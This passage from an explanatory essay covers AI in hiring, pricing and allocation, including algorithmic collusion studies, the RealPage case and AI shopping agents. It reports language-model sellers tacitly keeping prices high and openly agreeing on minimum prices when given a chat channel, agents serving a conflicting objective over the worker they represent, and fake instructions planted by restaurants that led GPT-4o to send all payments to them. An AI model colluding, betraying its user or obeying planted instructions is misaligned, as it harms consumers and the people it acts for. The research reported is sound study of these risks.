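Their simulations support this concern. Firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, and those that started with the same information made worse choices than those that started with different information. The best hires came from a single model that combined everything the separate firms knew. One shared model can therefore outperform many separate ones, but somebody has to collect that information, which may include the opinions of the hiring managers the model was meant to replace.

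### Examinations, credit files and lotteries

Human institutions can be just as uniform. A national entrance exam sets one standard for every university, so a student who is ill on exam day may lose a place at all of them. Most American lenders consult the same three credit bureaus, so a debt recorded against the wrong person can count against her at many banks. Some school systems break ties at popular schools by giving each child a single lottery number that applies at every school. Hedden and Raghavan note that this places more children at one of their top choices than running a separate lottery at each school.

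People put up with this uniformity partly because it comes with safeguards. Students know the syllabus and can usually sit the examination again. American law lets borrowers see their credit files and dispute mistakes, and one correction at a bureau helps with every lender that uses it. By contrast, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could carry the result into every application during that time. A shared hiring model would be easier to defend if it offered a retest and a way to correct the record.

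### What would reduce systemic rejection

Using several vendors helps if their models differ. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 randomly chosen models left far fewer people without an interview than one shared model. But vendors may build on the same language model or train on the same data. An employer that picks an unusual model may also get worse recruits. In the same study, employers made the best hires with each company's latest model, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. A buyer can check whether two models share errors by running the original applications of its most successful staff through each and counting how many people both would have rejected.

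Deliberate randomness more reliably keeps employers from all rejecting the same people, and Creel prefers it. An employer with 100 applicants and 30 interview places could give 24 places to the model's top choices and fill the other six by lottery from the remaining 76 applicants. Each of those 76 would have a 7.9% chance of an interview. Someone who ranked outside the top 24 at ten such employers would have a 56% chance of at least one interview (1 − (70/76)¹⁰). Without the lottery, someone who ranked below 30th at all ten would get none. The lottery would also show employers how well people rejected by the model perform.

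A lottery deliberately adds noise, which lowers accuracy as noise usually does, and the applicants ranked 25th to 30th are no longer guaranteed an interview. It does least harm among applicants whose scores from the model are nearly equal. Each employer also needs to hold its own draw. If the vendor randomizes each applicant's score once and sends the same result to every client, the lottery only changes which applicants are rejected everywhere.

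A second route to a decision can correct a mistake directly because it brings in new information. For example, an employer could offer a paid work trial, or a lender could look at a borrower's bank statements. Whoever judges the result shouldn't see the model's score, which might sway them. The route also helps only the people who use it. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 200 suitable applicants, and a work trial would correctly identify 80% of them. If all 200 take the trial, it corrects 160 rejections, but if only one in ten asks for it, it corrects 16. The employer will therefore find more suitable applicants by inviting some of those it rejected to a trial than by waiting for complaints.

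A single employer has little reason to pay for these measures, since much of the benefit goes to applicants and other firms. Its records also don't show whether the people it rejected found work elsewhere. A vendor with many clients can track the same person's applications across employers, so regulators who want to know how many people are rejected everywhere they apply should start with the vendors' data, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

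## Checking how automated prices react to one another

The best price for one petrol station depends on what the station across the road charges, whereas an employer's model gives an applicant the same score whatever other employers do. Two pricing programs that each do what their owners asked can therefore settle on prices that leave drivers worse off, even if they share no code, data or vendor.

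Sellers sometimes hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Petrol station owners could do this long before they had pricing software, so a fair comparison has to show whether programs do it more easily than people do.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose n petrol stations sell identical fuel and have identical costs. A single owner of all the stations would charge the monopoly price and earn a total profit of M in each period. If the stations have separate owners who all charge that price, each owner earns M/n per period. One owner could cut the price by a cent, take every customer and earn almost M in that period. But if the others respond by selling at cost from then on, that owner earns nothing in later periods.

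Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar received next period. Keeping the high price is worth M/n now, δM/n next period, δ²M/n in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to M/(n(1 − δ)). This is at least as much as the M from undercutting when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With 12 stations, the discount factor has to be at least 1 − 1/12 = 0.917 for the high price to hold. At 10% annual interest, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 = 0.909 today, so stations that could change their prices only once a year would undercut one another. If they change prices daily, the discount factor rises to 0.9997. Keeping the high price is then worth about 319 days of the whole market's monopoly profit to each station, compared with one day's profit from undercutting.

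This assumes that each station could serve the whole market, that demand is steady, that no new station opens and that nobody knows when the competition will end. Above all, it assumes that every station sees its rivals' prices and responds in the next period. If rivals take a year to notice a secret discount, the yearly figure applies no matter how often prices change. Petrol stations display their prices on signs, so they fit the model better than cement companies that negotiate each contract in private.

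If the condition holds, a high price can last, but it won't necessarily arise. Under the formula, 3,830 stations that reprice daily could hold the monopoly price, though nobody expects them to. A manager who changes the sign by hand every morning meets the condition as easily as a program does. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium of the same game, so theory can't predict which price the sellers will reach.

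### How learning programs came to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers to find out whether pricing programs reach high prices on their own. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only both sellers' prices from the previous period. It kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price after that pair of past prices.

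After each period, the program updated the cell it had just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the new situation)

The 0.95 is the discount factor. If the cell held 100, the seller earned 6 and the best estimate for the new situation was 110, the new estimate would be 85 + 0.15 × 110.5 = 101.6. At first the program chose prices at random, but over time it chose the price with the highest estimate more often. The two programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

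Because the products differed slightly, the competitive price was 1.47, above the cost of 1. The monopoly price was about 1.92. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs' profits averaged 85% over 1,000 simulations, and between 70% and 90% with other learning settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both sellers had been charging 1.78. The other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The price war cost the seller that started it 3 to 4% of its long-run profit, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

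After a small forced cut, the program whose price had been cut lowered it again as soon as it regained control, which suggests that it had learned to price as if a price war would follow. Two further checks support this reading. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a rival for cutting its price, priced almost competitively. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and much of that remaining gain may come from the programs having only 15 prices to choose from.

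Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the program in another computer language and got the same profit gains and price wars. The programs don't need a perfect view of their rivals to collude. In Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, they learned to start a price war whenever they observed low prices, even when the cause was weak demand and nobody had cheated.

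### Objections about time and realism

The programs in the main experiment needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one typical setting the average was 850,000, or more than 2,300 years of daily price changes or 97 years of hourly ones. A firm can't wait that long, but prices began to rise much earlier.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw no immediate reason for alarm. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* objects that the experiment also commits both competitors to the same program, with the same settings and the same list of prices, starting at the same moment. The first alternative pricing rule that the researchers tried earned more, so a firm free to choose would switch. They argue that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to achieve this much coordination.

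Other learning methods also compete more. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven standard methods, not including Q-learning, and also paired each method with itself. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price. One method kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself, so a buyer can't assume every program will keep prices competitive.

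Evidence from a real market is harder to dismiss as a product of the simulation. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the stations didn't announce when they installed it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred the installation dates from sudden, lasting changes in how a station priced, such as how often it changed its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

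A station might install pricing software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison of margins before and after. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since headquarters doesn't base its decision on one station's neighbourhood. They found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

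The study can't show what the programs were doing, because nobody outside the companies could inspect them. They may have learned to punish price cuts. But a fixed rule that matches every cut within minutes would also raise margins, because a station would gain little from cutting its price. Drivers pay more in either case, though a regulator would find the fixed rule much easier to identify.

### Language models reach high prices sooner

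A language model doesn't have to begin with random prices, which removes much of the objection about time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each seller saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, plus the notes it had written to itself. The instructions made long-run profit the priority and didn't mention cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, or about ten months if the sellers changed prices daily.

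Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability. Another encouraged risky experiments and added that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and almost monopoly profits. When asked, the model given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

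The sellers' notes often included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran the simulation from an earlier point, with a seller's plan replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

Fish and colleagues tried to lower prices by telling the models that earlier profit is always better than later profit, since sellers who care less about the future should undercut more. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models wrote about price wars more often.

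They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. With the first version of the instructions, its average price was 1.79, and its profit gain was about 43% on the scale used for Q-learning. The newer model's average price was therefore still above the competitive level but below the monopoly level. In a study published by Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026), Neves and Bussmann also found that pairs of language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

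Real competitors will differ from each other more than these pairs do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several such differences using sellers built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They instructed "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
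| A large and a small language model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient model and one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Five sellers need a discount factor of only 0.8 in the simple formula, so the fall to 3% is probably due more to difficulty coordinating than to impatience. The result for a large and a small model is less reassuring, because the small model followed the large one's lead. A second model, GPT-5-mini, showed the same main patterns and responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

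How a firm connects the model to its prices also affects how high those prices are. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models that were given the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Models that were given only a summary and revised a range of prices every 25 periods set prices closer to the competitive level over time when they competed with one another. When a model with one set-up competed against a model with the other, one seller sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged well above cost.

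All these sellers could communicate only through their prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an informal write-up, reports that models from every major developer openly agreed on minimum prices when given an optional chat channel. A few of the simulated vending businesses emailed similar proposals to one another. A firm can prevent such explicit agreements by not giving its pricing program a way to message rivals, but that doesn't stop tacit collusion.

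### What people do in the same position

Human cartels can do more damage than the algorithms in any of these experiments, because their members can agree on exact prices and divide up customers. In the 1990s, executives of Archer Daniels Midland, an American food company, met their foreign competitors to fix the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. One of the executives helped the FBI record the meetings, and in 1996 the company agreed to pay a $100 million fine.

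People also collude without meeting. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos showed in 2019 that petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had learned over years to raise prices on the same day of the week, without an agreement or a learning program. BP, the largest chain, led by experimenting with its own prices until the others followed.

Werner (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared people and programs directly by training Q-learning programs in a simple market, then having people compete there against one another or against the trained programs. With two sellers, all-program markets were more collusive than all-human markets, and mixed markets were about as collusive as all-human ones. With three sellers, markets with one program were more competitive than all-human markets. As more sellers used programs, prices rose and could exceed those in all-human markets, especially if the people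 were inexperienced.

As the number of sellers grows, collusion seems to decline faster among people than among pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues cite a review that found tacit collusion in laboratory experiments to be frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more. Their Q-learning programs still had a profit gain of 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs had far more practice than any laboratory participant, which may explain part of the difference.

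Pricing software therefore seems likely to increase tacit collusion most in markets with two or three sellers that all use it. Assad and colleagues also found higher margins in these markets. The evidence is weaker for larger markets and for sellers that use different kinds of program.

### Why a law against agreements fits machines poorly

The main American law against collusion, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids a "contract, combination... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. European law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". Charging the same high price as a rival isn't an offence in itself, so prosecutors look for meetings, messages or a confession. Cartel members can often escape punishment by being the first to confess. Neither approach helps when two programs have learned to avoid a price war, because nobody agreed to anything and the owners may not know what the programs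 are doing.

Fish and colleagues show how this could happen to honest firms. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. Several sellers could each get that answer, use the model in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

The law tolerates tacit collusion between people partly because forbidding it would be impractical. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its rivals would react. This argument is weaker for a program, since a court can order the owner to change the program's data or instructions. But a program without data on rivals' prices can't match their price cuts, so banning that data entirely could weaken competition.

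In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that regulators ban pricing programs that punish rivals for price cuts, instead of looking for an agreement between firms. A regulator could test for such punishment as Calvano and colleagues did, by making a simulated rival cut its price and recording how the program responds. If the program matches the cut, that may be ordinary competition. If it sets its price far below the rival's and raises it again once the rival does, it is probably punishing the cut.

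The test should use the owner's real instructions and data feed, several kinds of rival and a few rewordings of the instructions, because each of these affected the results in experiments. Testing would make it fairer to hold owners responsible for collusion, because they could no longer say they had no way to discover it. Collusion raises owners' profits, so they have little reason to test voluntarily.

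### RealPage and the landlords

The best-known American case raises an easier legal question because the competitors all dealt with the same vendor. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. A 2022 ProPublica investigation reported that the software helped landlords decide rents in a way that legal experts said could produce cartel-like behaviour. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and later added six large landlords. According to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026), the department alleged that RealPage collected non-public information from landlords and ran it through its software to align their rents.

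If that is true, the software collected each landlord's figures and sent back a price, as a cartel's secretary would. The landlords didn't have to speak to one another, but each had a contract with the software's vendor. As in the lawsuit against the recruitment vendor Workday, legal action against the vendor offered a way to change the software for all its customers at once.

RealPage settled the U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust suit in November 2025. The settlement bars its software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). According to ProPublica, RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. The company paid no financial penalty and admitted no wrongdoing (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles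 DOJ antitrust suit*, 2025). It complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about its software (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

Several landlords also settled. The judge approved the agreement with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). Because these defendants settled, the government never established in its case against them whether the software had raised rents, or by how much.

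### The new state laws

Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California* explains that some American courts have treated pricing software as unlawful in itself, while others have weighed its effects on competition case by case. Evidence that a program used competitors' information has often been important.

California changed its competition law in October 2025 with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. The law makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Coercing another firm into adopting such an algorithm's prices is a separate offence. Squire Patton Boggs' *State legislation increasingly targets pricing technologies* notes that the definition is broad and includes tools that use competitors' data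 to recommend prices.

New York went further, but only for rented homes. Its law, in force since December 2025, treats a landlord's knowing or reckless use of a rent-setting algorithm as an unlawful agreement in itself, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). A prosecutor therefore doesn't need evidence that landlords met. San Diego, San Francisco and Philadelphia have also passed bans.

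These laws suit RealPage better than they suit independent learning programs, and the kind of collusion in the experiments is still largely outside them. If two Californian petrol stations each buy a different program and both programs learn to avoid price wars, the stations haven't coerced anyone or clearly agreed to anything. New York's rule doesn't cover petrol.

### Prices tailored to one customer

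A program can also raise prices without help from rivals, by estimating how much each customer would pay. Suppose a landlord has two identical flats that cost $800 a month each to provide. One applicant would pay at most $1,000 and the other $1,400. If the landlord charges a single rent, the most profitable is $1,400, which leaves one flat empty. If the landlord sets a separate rent for each applicant, both flats are let and the poorer applicant gets a home. But if the second applicant would pay only $1,150, the most profitable single rent is $1,000, and both flats are let anyway. Separate rents would then only make the second tenant pay up to $150 a month more.

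Sellers have long charged different customers different prices without computers. A car dealer who haggles is guessing what each buyer will pay, and the guesses can be prejudiced. In a study published in 1991, Ian Ayres sent trained testers to dealers in the Chicago area and found that the dealers offered white men better prices than women or Black testers who bargained the same way. Sellers also charge different prices when they offer ordinary discounts, such as lower fares for students, but the rule is public and customers can see whether they qualify. Someone haggling knows that the price is negotiable, but an online customer may not know that anyone else would see a different price.

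Mondaq's *Is the Price Right* reports that a 2025 New York law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a personalised price, with exemptions for ride-sharing apps and insurers, among others. A federal judge dismissed a challenge to the law, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*. The notice doesn't help customers much unless they can also find out what others pay.

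Personalised prices may also make tacit collusion harder, because a rival can't punish a discount that only one customer sees. This advantage disappears if competing sellers send their individual prices to the same vendor.

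## Deciding whether a machine can stand in for a market

A program that sets the price at a petrol station acts within a market. It may charge too much, especially if it has learned to avoid price wars, but drivers can still buy elsewhere or stay at home. If a program instead decided how many litres each driver received, it would replace the market. Drivers would no longer compete on price, but somebody would have to decide how urgently each driver needed the fuel.

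Large firms already allocate some goods without a market. Walmart's headquarters decides what each shop stocks, and the shops don't bid against one another for it. Economists argued about whether a whole economy could run this way long before anyone could attempt it with computers.

### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state could not plan production rationally. In the economy he described, people could still trade consumer goods such as bread, so these could have prices. But the state owned every factory, mine and machine, so nobody bought or sold steel or cranes, and they had no prices.

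Suppose planners can build a bridge in two ways. One design takes 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of work, and the other takes 600 tonnes and 80,000 hours. Engineers can confirm that both bridges will stand, but not which design wastes less, because that depends on what else the steel and the workers could have produced. Prices make the comparison easy. The second design uses 400 fewer tonnes of steel but 30,000 more hours of work, so if an hour costs $20, it is cheaper whenever steel costs more than $1,500 a tonne.

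The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find such prices without private owners. A planning board would announce prices, and the managers of state firms would choose the cheapest production methods at those prices. If they ordered more steel than the mills produced, the board would raise the price of steel, and if steel piled up, it would lower the price. Economists had already shown that the right prices are the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations. Lange's board could reach them by trial and error, much as a market does.

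Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that the data in those equations are never "given" to a single mind. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is standing idle. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and statistics lose it by lumping together goods that differ in quality or location. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot had to decide, and that prices would give them the little they needed to know about everything else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without hearing about the mine.

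Hayek accepted that one mind with all the data could conceivably reach the same result as a market. But even that mind would need a number for each resource, like a price, that reflects its value in other uses. Otherwise it would have to rework the whole plan after every small change.

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that he would now put the equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He compared the market to a pre-electronic computing device. He added that the market adjusts slowly, that it can swing between shortage and glut, and that every price change along the way makes somebody poorer. He still thought that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and would leave those to the market.

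### Computing, knowledge and honesty

Planners have to compute a plan, gather the knowledge it requires, and get people to report that knowledge truthfully. Lange's computer helps only with the computing, which is also where machines have improved most. Standard software can now solve planning problems with millions of variables if the relationships between them are simple enough. A whole economy is larger and changes while the program runs, but the difficulty of computing a plan is no longer the strongest reason to doubt that planning could work.

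Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is also overcoming Hayek's obstacle by turning what local people know into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters process far more of it. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples.

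Their model compares a chain whose headquarters owns every outlet with one whose local managers own them. Managers who own their outlets have more reason to put effort into them, because they would keep some of the benefit if they fell out with headquarters. Central ownership makes it possible to coordinate the outlets. If local knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better in the model. If it can, central ownership is sure to be better when

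λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of outlets and K is the number that headquarters can track. Coordination makes a manager's extra effort λ times as productive, and α is the share of the uncoordinated benefit that the manager could get without headquarters. With 20 outlets and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort 4.9 times as productive to meet the condition if headquarters can track only five outlets, but only 1.2 times as productive if AI lets it track all 20.

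In a reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. A restaurant franchise keeps much of its expertise in marketing and supply at headquarters, while the local owner follows a manual. With a good enough AI system, the owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about socialism. This doubt seems justified, because Walmart plans using prices it doesn't set. It knows what lorries and labour cost because other firms bid for them, and a planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices to use.

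Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines do worse in rare situations that have left little data, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. But Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, so the exceptions cover much of what worried him.

Collecting knowledge can also reduce how much of it people produce. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a model in which people who work out what suits their own situation also add a little to what everyone knows. Tailored advice from AI agents replaces this effort, so the common stock of knowledge can shrink.

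People may also hide what they know. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found in a survey experiment that American workers held back expertise once they knew it could train AI systems to do their work. Soviet factory managers had a similar reason to understate what they could produce, since planners tended to raise next year's target for any factory that beat this year's.

### One flat and two tenants

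Suppose a housing association has one free ground-floor flat, and two tenants, Ana and Ben, want to move into it. A program asks each of them to rate their need from 0 to 10 and gives the flat to whoever reports the higher number. Ana can hardly climb stairs, so her honest answer is 8. Ben would like the garden, and his honest answer is 3. But Ben loses nothing by claiming 10, and Ana then has to claim 10 as well. The program draws lots to break the tie, which cuts Ana's chance of getting the flat from certainty to one half, and a more powerful program would do no better with the same two numbers.

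In 1961, the economist William Vickrey described a payment rule that removes the gain from exaggerating. Each tenant states the most they would pay per month for the flat, on top of the usual rent. The tenant with the higher figure gets the flat but pays the other tenant's figure. Suppose the flat is worth $60 a month to Ana and $90 to Ben. If both are honest, Ben gets it for $60 and is $30 better off. If Ana exaggerates and says $100, she gets the flat but pays $90 for something worth $60 to her, so she loses $30. Ben can't save money by naming a lower figure, because his payment depends only on Ana's.

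This works for any values. A tenant's own figure affects whether they get the flat, but not what they pay for it. They want the flat exactly when it is worth more to them than the other tenant's figure, and answering honestly gets it for them in exactly those cases, whatever the other tenant says.

Economists have extended the rule to many people and goods by charging each person for the loss their share causes everyone else. This can take a lot of computing, which better machines make easier. The rule can still fail if people collude, for example if Ana agrees to say $0 and Ben pays her afterwards.

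AI can also make some lies easier to detect. A program could check Ana's claim about the stairs against her medical records, if she allows it, but no record shows how much Ben would enjoy a garden. The program could try to infer his enjoyment from his behavior, but tenants who knew that would visit the garden more often. Better AI therefore helps detect lies mainly when a claim can be checked against evidence that is hard to fake.

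### Whose wants count

Ana and Ben answered honestly under Vickrey's rule, and Ben got the flat, although Ana needs it more. Ben may have offered more because he wants the flat more or because he earns more, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Markets have the same weakness, because they weight people's wants by their ability to pay.

A planner can avoid weighting by wealth but has to choose some other weights, such as how many points a bad knee gets compared with a child who has no bedroom. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, which deals with computing a plan for a whole economy, takes the plan's requirements as given. Lange's example of an aim was the fastest growth of national income over some period. A computer can plan for that growth, but somebody still has to decide that it matters more than, say, shorter working hours.

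Some economists would divide the two tasks by redistributing money first and then letting people trade. Feeding America, which supplies food banks across the United States, has done this on a small scale since 2005. It gives food banks an artificial currency to bid for donated food, and those that serve more poor people get more of it. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can save its currency for pasta, and one with rich donors can't use their dollars to outbid the others. Feeding America still has to decide how much currency each food bank receives.

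Markets also leave people free to say no. If Ana dislikes a landlord's offer, she can look for another landlord, but if one program allocated all the housing in the city, she would have no alternative. Losing that choice matters even if the program is usually right, because tenants who leave give a landlord a reason to improve. The program could preserve some of this freedom by letting people refuse an offer without losing their place in the queue.

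### Allocation without prices

Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, so people need another way to match patients with living donors. Suppose a woman wants to give a kidney to her husband but their blood types are incompatible, and another couple has the same problem. If each donor's kidney suits the other patient, the couples can swap. Kidney exchange programs use software to search a pool of such pairs for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants or best meets a similar goal.

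All three obstacles to planning are small here. A computer can search the whole pool, blood and tissue tests provide most of the information needed, and patients can't fake compatibility. Most people also agree that more transplants are better, although doctors and officials still have to decide how much priority to give children or patients who are hard to match.

Hospitals can still manipulate the system. A hospital with two patient-donor pairs who could swap with each other can arrange both transplants itself. If it enters them in the national pool, the software may match only one pair, because this allows more transplants elsewhere. The economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth have shown that this gives hospitals a reason to withhold the pairs that are easiest to match, which leaves fewer transplants for everyone else.

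School places show that honesty doesn't always require payment. Until 2005, Boston assigned as many children as it could to the school they listed first. A child who aimed for a popular school and missed could find that the second choice had already filled up, so well-informed parents listed a safer school first. The city then adopted a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had described in 1962:

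1. Each child applies to their favourite school.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and a school may drop a child it was holding in favour of one with higher priority.
4. The procedure ends when no rejected child has a school left to try.

No place is final until the end, so a child loses nothing by trying for a favourite school first, and parents can list schools in the order they prefer them. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly a family feels, so a child who slightly prefers a school counts the same as one who badly needs it, unless the city gives the second child priority. Money can also matter indirectly, because parents can buy a house near a good school that favours children who live nearby.

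None of these systems needed advanced AI. Most of the work went into choosing the aim and finding rules that people couldn't easily exploit.

### AI agents that trade for people

AI could also make markets cheaper to use instead of replacing them. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to act as personal shoppers that research products and compare prices, which would lower the cost of making a deal. If Coase was right that firms do work themselves when buying it on the market would cost more, lowering that cost should lead them to outsource more of it. This would work against the centralisation that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict.

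The formal case for markets is the First Welfare Theorem. Roughly, if there is a market for everything people care about, nobody can influence prices alone, and trades have no side effects on others, then competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem also assumes that the person who chooses is the person whose welfare counts, which isn't the case when an AI shops for someone.

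According to Hadfield and Koh, AI agents' buying mistakes do little damage to prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, although individual customers still get some things they didn't want. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or the same seller has manipulated them, prices can stop reflecting what people want, which weakens Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the market.

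An agent may also serve somebody other than its user. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, had five AI models choose working hours for invented workers in 4,500 runs. Each option came with a score for how good it was. Models told only to serve the worker always picked the highest-scoring option. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude still usually did, but GLM tended to choose a lower income for the worker and GPT-mini a higher one. An observer who saw only the workers' incomes couldn't tell whether the agents had served them well.

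Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested a whole market of AI agents. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

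benefit = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted, and fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dish cost $11 on average and the agent bought it for $11 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gained $11. If the customer required live music and the restaurant had none, the customer lost $11.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers when each agent received the three best matches. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. But as the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

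Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. A customer loses nothing by taking the first acceptable offer if the later ones are no better. But if most agents do this, their mistakes don't cancel out, and a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less.

Some restaurants in the experiment tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards or fake instructions to choose them. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the manipulative restaurant.

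Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment, and the simulated businesses could not learn from experience, as real ones would. The researchers compared the agents with simple rules and a calculated optimum, not with human shoppers, who sometimes take the first acceptable offer too. The experiment therefore shows where such markets can go wrong, but not whether people would do better by shopping for themselves.

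A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then delivering them together. This might work quite well, because the leading models showed little preference for the business listed first in search results.

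## Counting the effects of many delegations together

People may not be better off after thousands of organisations delegate work to AI systems, even if each organisation, such as a call-centre company or a welfare agency, has tested its system and correctly found that it does better than its staff. Suppose a country's workers can win concessions from the government by striking, as long as the strike stops at least 30% of the country's output. At first, all output depends on them. Organisations then delegate work to AI systems, and each delegation covers 1% of output. After 70 delegations, a general strike would still stop 30% of output. The next delegation cuts this to 29%, and workers can no longer win concessions by threatening to strike. An inspector who examined only the 71st delegation would miss this effect, because the system does its job well, just as the first one did.

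Researchers disagree about whether losses like this are likely, and the dispute began as one about agency costs.

### Whether delegates' gains stay modest

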